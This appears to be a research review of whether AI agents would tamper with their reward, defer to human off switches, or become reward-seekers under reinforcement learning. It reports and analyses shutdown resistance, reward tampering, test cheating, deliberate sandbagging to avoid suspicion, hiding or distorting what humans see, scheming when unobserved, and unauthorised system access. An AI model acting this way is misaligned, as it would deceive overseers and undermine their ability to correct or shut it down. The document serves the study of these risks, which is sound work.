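The calculation so far treats tampering as a single gamble, but Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent would experiment. People send a large reward to show that something in the world is satisfactory, and the agent has to work out what. It may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that", because every reward it receives arrives through the signal. The intended hypothesis, that they were satisfied by something else in the world, predicts the same rewards until something interferes with the signal. The agent can therefore test the two hypotheses against each other by interfering with the signal.

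Suppose honest work earns 0.6 points per cycle and the agent gives the signal hypothesis a probability of 0.05. As an experiment, the agent can put a picture of a perfect result in front of its camera for one cycle. If the signal hypothesis is right, it gets 1 point in that cycle and can get 1 point in every later one. If the intended hypothesis is right, it loses 0.6 points and goes back to work. With T cycles left, the agent expects 0.62T − 0.57 points if it tries the experiment and 0.6T if it works honestly, so the experiment is the better choice if at least 29 cycles remain. With a probability of 0.01, at least 149 cycles must remain. A small probability is enough because the agent risks only one cycle's reward.

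Cohen and colleagues' argument rests on six assumptions.

- The agent comes up with hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
- It has no strong initial bias against the signal hypothesis.
- The experiment is cheap under both hypotheses.
- If the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, it can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
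- It can probably beat weaker opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions give the agent a reason to intervene in its reward, and the last two suggest that it would succeed. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that the assumption about what an agent can do fails for a system limited to a few simple actions, but that internet access could make many complex actions available.

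The third assumption is open to dispute, since designers would presumably want exactly such a bias. In a later comment, Cohen replies that the bias would have to be very strong. Advanced agents need to test rival explanations of their reward to do some tasks, and an agent with a long horizon would probably try wireheading "just in case", even if it found the intended explanation much more plausible. Cohen mentions chess as a possible exception, because the intended explanation may be much simpler there.

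Another objection is that an agent can believe tampering would bring reward and still not want that reward. A monk may correctly predict that a drug would feel better than any meditation, and refuse it because it would change what he cares about. A defender of the argument can answer that if an agent revises its idea of success to match the rewards it receives, and then pursues success, it is pursuing reward whatever its deeper motive. But someone who plays video games for the love of playing wouldn't count a hacked score as a success. The two sides disagree about whether reward defines the agent's goal or only helped to form it.

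According to the published abstract, the agent that Cohen and colleagues analyse has "a learned goal", so their argument seems to cover value learners too. How far it applies depends on the likelihood. Suppose a value learner takes readings at face value and puts a picture of diamonds in front of its camera. It gets a high reading while the goal area is empty, so it rules out the task goal and becomes certain of the signal goal. Now suppose a second value learner has a likelihood that accounts for the picture. Both goals then predict the same reading, and the probability of the signal goal stays at 0.05. This agent learns nothing from the experiment, so it has no reason to run it for information. But it still faces the original gamble and will tamper if K is large enough.

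Cohen and colleagues discuss several remedies and raise concerns about each. These include short horizons, imitating people, risk aversion, and quantilization, which means choosing at random among the better options in some set of ordinary ones. They also consider inverse reinforcement learning, which would remove the reward signal as the source of evidence, but the agent would need an accurate planner to interpret what people do.

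### Where a prior could come from

The most general proposal is to favour simple utility functions. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI's prior, which halves the probability for each extra bit of description, as covering reward functions as well as environments. No agent earns more reward than AIXI on average over this prior, although another agent may do better in a particular environment.

This helps against the signal goal only if the intended goal has a shorter description. If the signal goal takes 20 more bits to describe than the intended goal, its probability is about one in a million, and tampering in the earlier example is worthwhile only when K is above 10 million. If it takes 20 fewer bits, the intended goal has a probability of about one in a million instead. A definition of checkmate in chess may well be shorter than a description of the agent's own sensors, but a description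 of a goal like making people happy could plausibly be longer.

There is also no neutral way to measure simplicity. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reviews earlier proofs that with a badly chosen universal prior, AIXI may never act optimally. If a policy does not perform too badly in the true environment, some prior makes AIXI follow it forever. Such a prior can give high probability to environments where any departure from the policy leads to permanent disaster. The agent then never departs from the policy, so it never finds out that the disaster would not happen. A value learner with a similar prior might never ask anyone about its goal.

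Designers could instead start from what they know about people. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest using the fact that people often agree about when someone is being irrational. They also describe a promising attempt that starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of an agent with systematic biases.

Sotala draws on psychology and reinforcement learning theory to work out which utility functions belong in the pool. On this account, human values are concepts that group situations in which a person has been rewarded before, and people come to value those situations for their own sake. The feelings attached to a concept carry at least part of its value, and they shift with context. Rats deprived of salt, for example, start to like an intensely salty taste that they normally dislike. A pool built on this theory would consist of functions defined over human concepts,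 but Sotala calls the definition preliminary. It also leaves out things that people want without liking, because these may be closer to compulsions than to values.

Everitt and Hutter extract a prior from forecasts in a few trusted states. This method needs no theory of human psychology, though someone still has to choose the pool. They also suggest that a simplicity prior over environments and one over utility functions might match closely enough to satisfy their constraint on tampering, but leave this as an open problem.

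### Stating the goal and admitting ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter, who cite Cohen and colleagues' argument as a motivation, do not use a prior over goals. In their version of AIXI, the designers state the utility function, and the agent is uncertain only about its environment. They prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function. Roughly, a utility function is continuous if events far enough in the future make almost no difference to it. To show why they need this condition, they describe an agent that gets a reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t. The agent has no best policy because waiting one more step is always better, even though its utility never exceeds 1.

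Some of the programs in AIXI's prior stop making predictions partway through a history. Martin and colleagues interpreted this as death, but Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it as ignorance. The agent then considers every way of filling in the missing probabilities and values each policy by its worst case.

Treating the end of the interaction as death or as ignorance can reverse a decision. In one example, a safe action gives 1 point per step, and a risky one gives 2 but has a one in two chance of ending the interaction at each step. The first step has a weight of one half, and the weight halves at every later step. If the end means death, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If it means ignorance, the worst that can follow is the lowest possible reward, which is 1 point per step. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so the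 agent takes the risk.

Wyeth and Hutter apply this method to forecasts, but a designer could try applying it to goals. Suppose the agent knows only that the signal goal's probability is between 0 and 0.05. In the worst case tampering is worth nothing, while the task is worth 10 whatever the probability is, so the agent does the task however large K is. If the range starts at 0.01 instead of 0, the agent prefers tampering again once K exceeds 1,000. The method also works badly when the agent is unsure between legitimate goals. An agent that knows nothing about whether its guest wants tea or coffee would give both drinks a worst-case value of 0 and have no reason to serve either. Wyeth and Hutter say that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism.

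## Will an agent unsure of its goal leave its human teachers alone?

A value learner gets its evidence about human goals mostly from people, so it may have reasons to influence them as well as its own sensors. It could persuade them to want something else, press them for a truthful answer, or control what they see before they answer. A design that removes the incentive for one of these actions may leave the incentives for the others.

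One way to test a design is to imagine that the agent has a button that rewrites human brains, and ask whether pressing it would raise the agent's expected utility. The agent that would talk its guest into wanting coffee would press the button for the same reason. If the agent's goal instead depends on what the guest wanted beforehand, and it interprets the evidence correctly, it would learn nothing useful by rewriting the guest's brain. It might still press the button to quiet a guest who keeps getting in the way.

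Now suppose the button makes the guest tell the truth, and half of the guests who want coffee politely ask for tea. Asking is worth 4.2 points, while a truthful answer would be worth 5.2. The agent gains a point by forcing the truth, so it holds back only if it expects the guest's dislike to outweigh that point. If it sees a 20% chance that the guest will mind by 3 points, and otherwise thinks the guest won't mind, the expected loss is only 0.6 points and it presses the button. Good evidence and a fixed goal therefore don't protect people from interrogation unless the agent already gives enough weight to their dislike of it.

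### Sharing a goal with a human

Much of the work on these questions uses assistance games. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues introduced the original version in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a human and an AI assistant share a reward function that only the human knows. The assistant has to learn it from what the human does. Because both players act, the best joint plan can have the human teach and the assistant ask questions, without anyone programming these in as separate aims.

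An assistance game therefore combines a value learner with a human who chooses actions knowing the assistant will learn from them. Finding the best joint plan is extremely hard in general, but it can be approximated. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a system that helps effectively in the building game Minecraft, where there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

The standard definition assumes that the human's reward function never changes, so the assistant can't persuade the human to want something else. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences differ from round to round, but fixes the whole sequence before play begins, so the assistant still can't affect it. The remaining question is whether an assistant that can't change people's goals will let people stop it.

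### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that is considering one action and has three choices. It can take the action at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose the agent thinks the action is worth 3 to the human with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.0. A faultless human, who knows what the action is worth, will allow it in the first case and stop it in the second. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8.

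If U is the unknown value of the action, the advantage of deferring to a faultless human over the agent's best alternative is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the value of letting the human choose case by case, and the second is the value of choosing now, before knowing U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the difference is never negative and is positive whenever the agent gives some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad. They compare this to the theorem that free information never lowers expected utility.

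The agent has a reason to defer only if the human's choice depends on what the action is worth. If lightning struck the off switch half the time, deferring would be worth 0.5 instead of 1.0, and the agent would do better to disable the switch.

A human who makes mistakes lies somewhere in between. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

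0.6 × (1 − e) × 3 − 0.4 × e × 2 = 1.8 − 2.6e

This is more than 1.0 only if e is below about 31 per cent.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the calculation to any beliefs about U and to error rates that differ between good and bad actions. In this example, if the human lets every good action through, deferring is never worse than acting, however many bad actions also get through. But if the human stops every bad action and more than 44 per cent of the good ones, the agent does better to act without asking.

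Sometimes an agent is right to ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related result by Milli and colleagues that when people are not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions.

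The guarantee that an agent will defer rests on several conditions:

- The human chooses without error, and the agent receives the choice correctly.
- The agent's prior and its model of the reward are right.
- The human knows everything relevant that the agent knows.
- There is a single decision, and the human's choice is the only further evidence about it.
- Asking is free.
- The agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update correctly.

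Much of the later work consists of dropping one of these conditions and seeing what the agent does.

### As the agent becomes certain

Let p be the agent's probability that the action is worth 3. Acting is worth 5p − 2 and deferring to a faultless human is worth 3p, so the advantage of deferring is 2(1 − p).

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Advantage of deferring | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
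|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 6.9% |
| 0.99 | 2.95 | 2.97 | 0.02 | 0.67% |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | None |

An agent that is certain gains nothing by deferring to a human who never errs, and loses something by deferring to one who sometimes does. A confident agent will also bypass a fairly reliable human. If the agent is 99 per cent sure, for example, a human error rate of 1 per cent is too high for it to defer.

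Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulate an agent that receives a noisy estimate of a customer's preferences. If the agent treats the estimate as noisier than it is, it defers more readily but produces less value, because it uses what it knows less well. The loss grows with the number of actions the agent can choose from. The agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and designers then have to accept however much deference results.

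### Listening without obeying

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) drops the assumption that the agent learns what the human really wants. The agent might mishear the answer, or the human might lie or be mistaken about their own wishes. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob thinks the value of a hotel booking to its user, Alice, is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right, but only 40.5 − 41ε if her answer is misleading with probability ε. Rob therefore books without asking if ε is above about 1.2 per cent.

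Rob still doesn't mind hearing Alice's answer. If 2 per cent of answers are misleading, obeying her is worth about 39.7, while listening and then choosing freely is worth 40, because Rob will book regardless of her answer. The theorem about free information guarantees only that Rob is willing to listen, but deferring also removes his option to hear "no" and book anyway.

Neth grants that it can be rational for an agent with a reasonable prior to ignore answers that are probably wrong. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify people's preferences correctly in advance, and once answers can mislead, whether the agent defers depends on its prior. In Neth's higher-stakes example, Rob is quite confident in a plan to stop climate change that will permanently turn the sky orange, and carries it out without asking.

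Neth also objects that the agent may not value learning at all. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or that use ranges of probabilities, sometimes do better by their own standards if they avoid information. Even an ordinary expected-utility maximiser can rationally refuse free information if it suspects it won't update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable, so an advanced agent would have reason to suspect this. Nobody knows how often such agents would refuse to listen in practice, but Neth argues that one refusal could be enough if the harm were irreversible.

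### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and only then decide what to do. This may be the most important limitation of their game. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it into an objection known as the problem of fully updated deference.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that assigns equal probability to three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. All three are false. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI takes this as evidence against blue paperclips, which leaves the other two theories equally likely. Whether it makes only red paperclips, only yellow staples or half of each, it expects to achieve half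 of what is possible.

The argument for deference is that letting the programmer switch the AI off could be better. People would then pursue their own goals, and the AI may expect the result to score, say, 0.6 on whichever theory is right. But the AI can also stay on, find out whether people prefer red paperclips or yellow staples, and make whichever they prefer. If learning this takes few resources, staying on is worth nearly 1, so the AI refuses to let anyone switch it off.

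The AI resists even before it has learned the answer, because it can foresee learning it. If designers made people's behaviour uninformative, the AI would have no reason to treat someone reaching for the off switch as a correction. Giving the AI doubts that no observation could resolve doesn't help either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent that can't learn more about its reward function behaves as if the average of the candidate reward functions were its known goal.

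Russell replied that an AI becomes certain of a terrible goal only if its designers give the true goal a prior probability of zero. An AI with a broader prior would converge gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission as it did so. Even if the true goal were missing but one of the candidate goals differed from it by only 0.1 per cent, people would probably do far better than they would without the AI's help. Russell also argued that continuing to observe is itself an action, which might use scarce resources or block a railway line. Unless the AI was sure that observing was harmless, it would have a reason to ask about that too.

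Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. Yudkowsky thought that under any learning rule people currently know how to write, the agent's average goal would by then be far from human values. The agent's best plan would be to "extract all the tangled info from the humans" and then act on it. If someone wrote a perfect rule, the agent would do what people want, but it still wouldn't let them change the rule.

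Some defenders of assistance games accept that a fully informed assistant may refuse to switch itself off, and don't regard this as a fault. Parents, for example, serve an angry toddler best by ignoring its wish that they were dead. These defenders also expect a patient agent to learn a lot before acting. If the agent has a billion years ahead of it, spending a thousand years on one more question about its goal uses only a millionth of its time.

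The disagreement is mainly about the prior. If the agent's candidate goals include the right one and it interprets people correctly, its refusal to stop may serve them well. If not, it will resist correction when people need to correct it. The same behaviour can fit opposite goals, so more observation won't necessarily fix the mistake. Uncertainty can make an agent cautious while it is still learning, but people still have to specify correctly how it learns.

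### A programmer's sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a small programming mistake can remove an agent's incentive to defer to the human. The agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which value is correct. In one case in ten, a sign error makes the agent think the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the human recommends.

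The sign error and the bad outcome coincide in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. The agent can never earn more than 2 in the other cases, so the game has a negative expected value whatever the human does. An off switch that the agent may choose to obey doesn't help, because a shutdown command gives the faulty agent no information that would change its decision.

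Carey then programs the agent to obey the switch whatever it believes. The human can now recommend the safe action and, if the agent ignores the recommendation, order it to shut down. This earns 1 when the agent works properly and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But if the agent can take a route on which the switch doesn't work, the faulty agent takes it. Compensating the agent for being shut down prevents this only if taking that route leaves it worse off. If the route benefits the agent even slightly, it still avoids the switch.

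An agent also cannot reliably detect such mistakes by checking how well it predicts people. Carey describes an agent whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It sees a human repeatedly choose the good one, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and then always performs the bad one. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that programmers could verify separately and that would work even if the agent's prior or reward function were wrong.

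### More rounds and the price of asking

In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave drop the single-decision condition. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the agent can take action A, worth −1 each time, or action B, worth 1. It proposes A in the first round, and the human tells it to shut down. It would obey in a single-round game, but with 99 rounds left it might find something better, so it does nothing for the rest of the round and then proposes B.

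Freedman and Gleave suggest giving the human a third answer, "wait", for cases where the proposal is bad but the agent should stay on. A shutdown command would then mean that no available action is worth taking, and the agent would have no reason to disobey. For this to work, the human must still judge correctly what the agent could do later. That becomes harder as plans get longer, so the human is likely to err more often.

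Breaking long plans into small steps would make them easier to judge, but the human would have to answer more questions, and each one takes time and effort. In the earlier example, an agent that is 60 per cent sure of its action will ask if a question lowers its score by less than 0.8 points, while one that is 99 per cent sure will ask only if the reduction is less than 0.02. Freedman and Gleave doubt that people would want full deference anyway. A household robot that asked permission before touching each mug would be nearly useless.

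### When the agent knows something the human does not

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the shared goal and the rational human, but lets each side have private information. In its example, an assistant has some code that would delete a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

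| Operating system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user doesn't know which kind of code the assistant has. On version 1.0, running the code yields −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, it yields 2 on average, so the user agrees. The expected value of always asking is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The assistant's best plan is to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code, which has an expected value of (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

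Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything the assistant knows, some optimal plan has the assistant always defer, and if the assistant knows everything the human knows, some optimal plan has it never defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information, giving the assistant less, or letting them exchange limited messages can make the assistant defer less often. More information or communication never lowers the best expected value, so designers may have to choose between an agent that achieves more and one that defers more often.

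### Controlling what people see

Emmons and colleagues examine whether an assistant that fully shares a human's goal would ever interfere with what the human sees. They count an action as interference if another action would have the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward but give the human more information.

In the simplest case, the assistant has no reason to interfere. Suppose it tries to install a program on a remote machine and succeeds half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the program is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a record of the installation, the human does best to skip the experiment and get 0. With a record, the human can run the experiment only when the program is installed, which raises the expected value to 0.5. The assistant therefore turns on logging, even though the log may reveal a failure. Emmons and colleagues prove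 that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere to achieve the best result.

An assistant may have a reason to interfere with what the human sees when it knows something the human doesn't. Suppose the human is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the rest of the system. If the assistant can't send a message, its best plan is to hide the incompatible versions. A human who knows this policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, so hiding versions is interference only when the action is considered apart from the policy. A message would work as well if the human had time to read it and understood it.

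More troublingly, the assistant can have an incentive to mislead the human in order to learn her preferences. For example, she may be choosing between two computers built for ordinary processing, while the assistant will have to choose for her later and would choose better if it knew whether she prefers machines built for graphics processing. It can make one of the two computers look like a graphics machine and see which she picks. If she simply picks whichever option looks best, misleading her is the assistant's best way to learn her preference. This incentive comes from the value of information itself, and it disappears if she can easily state her preference.

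Human mistakes can also give the assistant a reason to interfere. Suppose one of two settings for a command is worth nothing, and the other is worth either 1 or 7. A manual gives the exact values, while a summary identifies only the better setting. Emmons and colleagues model a human who makes more mistakes when the difference between the settings is small. With the manual, this human gets about 3.86 on average. With the summary, the better setting always has an expected value of 4, and the human gets about 3.93, so the assistant withholds the manual.

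Emmons and colleagues also simulated a human choosing among five products, with an assistant that knew things about some of them that the human didn't. The assistant could hide products, but this also hid what the human knew about them. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only lowered the expected reward. The more private information it had, the more it gained by hiding some. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best to make the choice itself by hiding all but one product.

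In all these cases the assistant acts for the human's benefit, as judged by a goal they share. But a person who sees only the shortened list can't easily tell it from an assistant that hides things for a worse reason.

### Deference as a separate aim

Some researchers no longer rely on uncertainty to produce deference. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no single reward function, added up over time, can meet all of Soares and colleagues' criteria for accepting correction in every environment of a broad class. It proposes several reward functions in strict order of priority, so the agent considers its task only after satisfying those concerned with safety. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game but adds a shutdown command to the human's message. It requires preferences about shutdown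 and outcomes to be independent of each other. A strict order of priorities can give an agent a reason to defer even when it is certain about its task, but its designers still have to define deference correctly.

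## Does the argument apply to AI systems trained with reinforcement learning?

The theory's ideal agents use an equation to choose each action, but developers don't write such an equation into a language model. They start with a neural network that predicts text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs score well. Dewey's argument against reinforcement learners therefore applies to such a system only if training leads it to do something like pursue reward. For the argument in favor of value learners to apply, some part of the system must represent several possible goals and weigh them by evidence.

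### One reward function from many judgements

Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. This is a second network that gives each answer a score, r. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

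If people choose A three times in four, the best-fitting scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original network.

Human judgements are evidence about a goal here, as they are for a value learner, but the fitting step turns them into a single reward function. Suppose three quarters of users want short answers and the rest want long ones. Short answers then score 1.1 higher than long ones, as they would if every user mildly preferred short answers. If the right length is worth 1, the wrong length is worth 0, and asking a clarifying question subtracts 0.1, a value learner would ask, because asking has an expected utility of 0.9 and a short answer has 0.75. The chatbot is trained only on the scores, so it learns to answer briefly unless the judges also happened to like the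 clarifying question.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) note in *AssistanceZero* that the conversations compared in RLHF differ only in the assistant's last message. This discourages clarifying questions, whose benefit comes later in the conversation. They add that people can be fooled into approving unhelpful answers, so training can encourage deception.

A chatbot trained with RLHF has little opportunity to tamper with its reward, since the reward model runs on the developers' machines and a system that only writes text can't edit it. The chatbot can still game the reward model with answers that look better than they are. Coding agents, by contrast, often train with verifiable rewards, which a program computes, for example by running unit tests (short automatic checks of whether code works). An agent with access to files may be able to read or edit those tests.

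### Does reward become the goal?

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) challenges the step from "trained on reward" to "wants reward". In AIXI's equation, reward is the quantity the agent maximises. In the policy-gradient methods that Turner discusses, reward appears in the equation that changes the network after an attempt:

change in weights = step size × R × ∇ log π(a)

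R is the reward, π(a) is the probability the network gave to the action it took, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction of weight change that makes that action more likely. R determines how strongly training reinforces the action. The network does not need to receive R as an input or represent it.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. If the choice is between pizza with no reward and reward with no pizza, a reward optimizer takes the reward, while an agent that has come to value pizza takes the pizza. If pizza and reward always arrive together in training, the two agents earn the same score, so we can't tell from the score which one training has produced.

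Training with reinforcement learning may produce neither a value learner nor an agent that tries to maximize reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead.

Turner's argument also relies on the network forming goals before it is able to tamper with its reward. A network that never tampers during training gets no reinforcement for tampering. By the time it is capable enough to try, it may already have other goals that tampering would not serve. This resembles Dewey's argument that an agent with a fixed utility function won't rewrite it.

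That part of the argument is weaker for language models, which are trained on text about reward, graders and cheating AI before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward are therefore present for reinforcement learning to strengthen from the start. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that standard training won't produce it spontaneously. Critics add that a training method that involves no planning can produce a network that plans, so the simplicity of the update rule is weak evidence of what the finished network pursues.

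Steven Byrnes argues the opposite in *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*. A "behaviorist" reward function depends only on outward behaviour and its results, so it can't distinguish an honest agent from one that hasn't been caught. Suppose a household robot gains 5 points whenever it steals something useful and loses 20 if its owners notice. Where they notice half of all thefts, the robot loses an average of 5 points per theft. Where they notice one in ten, it gains an average of 3. Training therefore teaches the robot not to steal while it is being watched, and a robot that plans ahead can look for ways to avoid being watched.

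Byrnes is writing about future systems that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning and never stop learning, which makes them quite different from present language models. One critic of the post objects that training episodes are short, so training would favour secret power-seeking only if it increased reward within the episode. On this view, scheming might happen, but Byrnes's stronger claim doesn't follow. Byrnes worries that a set-up meant to produce only short-term desires could accidentally produce long-term ones.

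### When would reward-seeking win?

Both sides can agree that reward selects among habits of thought. They still need to establish when it selects the habit of working out what gets rewarded and then doing that, rather than a collection of skills tied to particular tasks.

*Physics of RL* offers a toy model of this competition. Every attempt at a task takes one of two routes, reasoning about reward or using a local skill. Training makes the higher-scoring route more common, and each route improves with practice. Changes in one training environment partly carry over to the others.

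A simplified calculation shows why the number of environments matters. Suppose reward-seeking begins in 1 per cent of attempts and has an early lead, which lasts until the local skill catches up. Suppose also that in one environment this lead multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by 7.4, which raises it to 7 per cent of attempts. With ten such environments, each passing on half its effect to every other, the multiplier applies 5.5 times and reward-seeking rises to 99.8 per cent.

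The result holds only if reward-seeking has that early lead, or is learned fast enough to gain one, and carries over at least as well as local skills do. *Physics of RL* concedes that several of its assumptions are unrealistic, including that practice on one route never helps the other. A reader also objected that thinking about reward takes extra work. If it works only by drawing on the local skill, training would not favour it over using that skill directly.

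Apollo Research published a more general treatment, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, on 3 December 2026. The paper, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers checked the framework on several training pipelines and models.

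Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of general motivations that all do as well as possible in training, and finds no special reason to expect it over the others. It also says that it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

"Reward" can also mean different things to a model: what the grader wants, what will change the model's weights, or a number in memory. *Physics of RL* doesn't specify which, and the difference matters for Dewey's argument. A model that pursues the number has a reason to overwrite it, while one that tries to satisfy the grader may go on doing so indefinitely, with good or bad results depending on the grader.

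### From rare tampering to common gaming

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues tested whether a language model would tamper with its reward. They trained it on increasingly serious exploits, from flattering users to altering a checklist, and then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. It rewrote that code in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. Nobody had trained it to do so, and a comparable model without the earlier training never did. Turner sees the low rate as support for the 2022 essay. The experiment is also the clearest early case of a language model generalising from gaming its reward to tampering with it.

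In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about possible exploits, then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used in real training. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the misbehaviour spreads because models come to treat the grader's approval as something separate from doing the task. Telling a model during training that the exploit is acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, reduces the effect but can still leave undesirable behaviour.

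Reward gaming is now easy to find in language models. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) put models into four games with built-in loopholes, one of which allowed reward tampering, and the models often learned to exploit them without being told to. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that leading models, before any training on the task, earned high visible reward in small grid worlds while doing worse on hidden safety objectives, and that reinforcement learning didn't correct this.

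Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from the developers' own reports and from outside testers:

- The testing organisation METR recorded a higher rate of detected cheating for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had run in the same set-up.
- A Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers to a task without authorisation and then handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
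- In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned.
- When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

The last item is the most informative for the dispute with Turner because it is an intervention, which showed that a representation of the grader contributed to earning reward.

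Harmful behaviour can also come from attachment to a task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It names two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither problem requires a model to have reward as its goal, so such incidents can't show what its goal is.

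### Changing what a model thinks its grader wants

A model that serves its developers behaves like one that serves its grader whenever the developers and the grader favor the same behavior. Højmark and colleagues separated the two kinds of model by changing models' beliefs. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and in the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The documents described only the preferences, not how an AI acted on them.

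Telling the model only about the grader's taste would have left the result ambiguous, since a helpful model might infer that users share it. When the users' taste conflicts with the grader's, a model that follows the grader can't be doing so on the users' behalf.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models that they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most cases. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible, but this kind of error would make the method overstate reward-seeking.

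They then applied the method to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by using it. One set of documents described a company where the grader rewarded finishing the task but the leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed this. A late snapshot broke its promise 87 per cent of the time under the first set and 9 per cent under the second. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

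| Model | Choice | Shift towards the grader's preference |
|---|---|---|
| o3, early in the run | Keep or break a promise | 16 points |
| o3, late in the run | Keep or break a promise | 78 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, original | Two ways to build a list in code | 33 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained to cheat on tests | Two ways to build a list in code | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, original | Two ways to build a list in code | 2 points |
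| Kimi K2.5, trained to cheat on tests | Two ways to build a list in code | 15 points |

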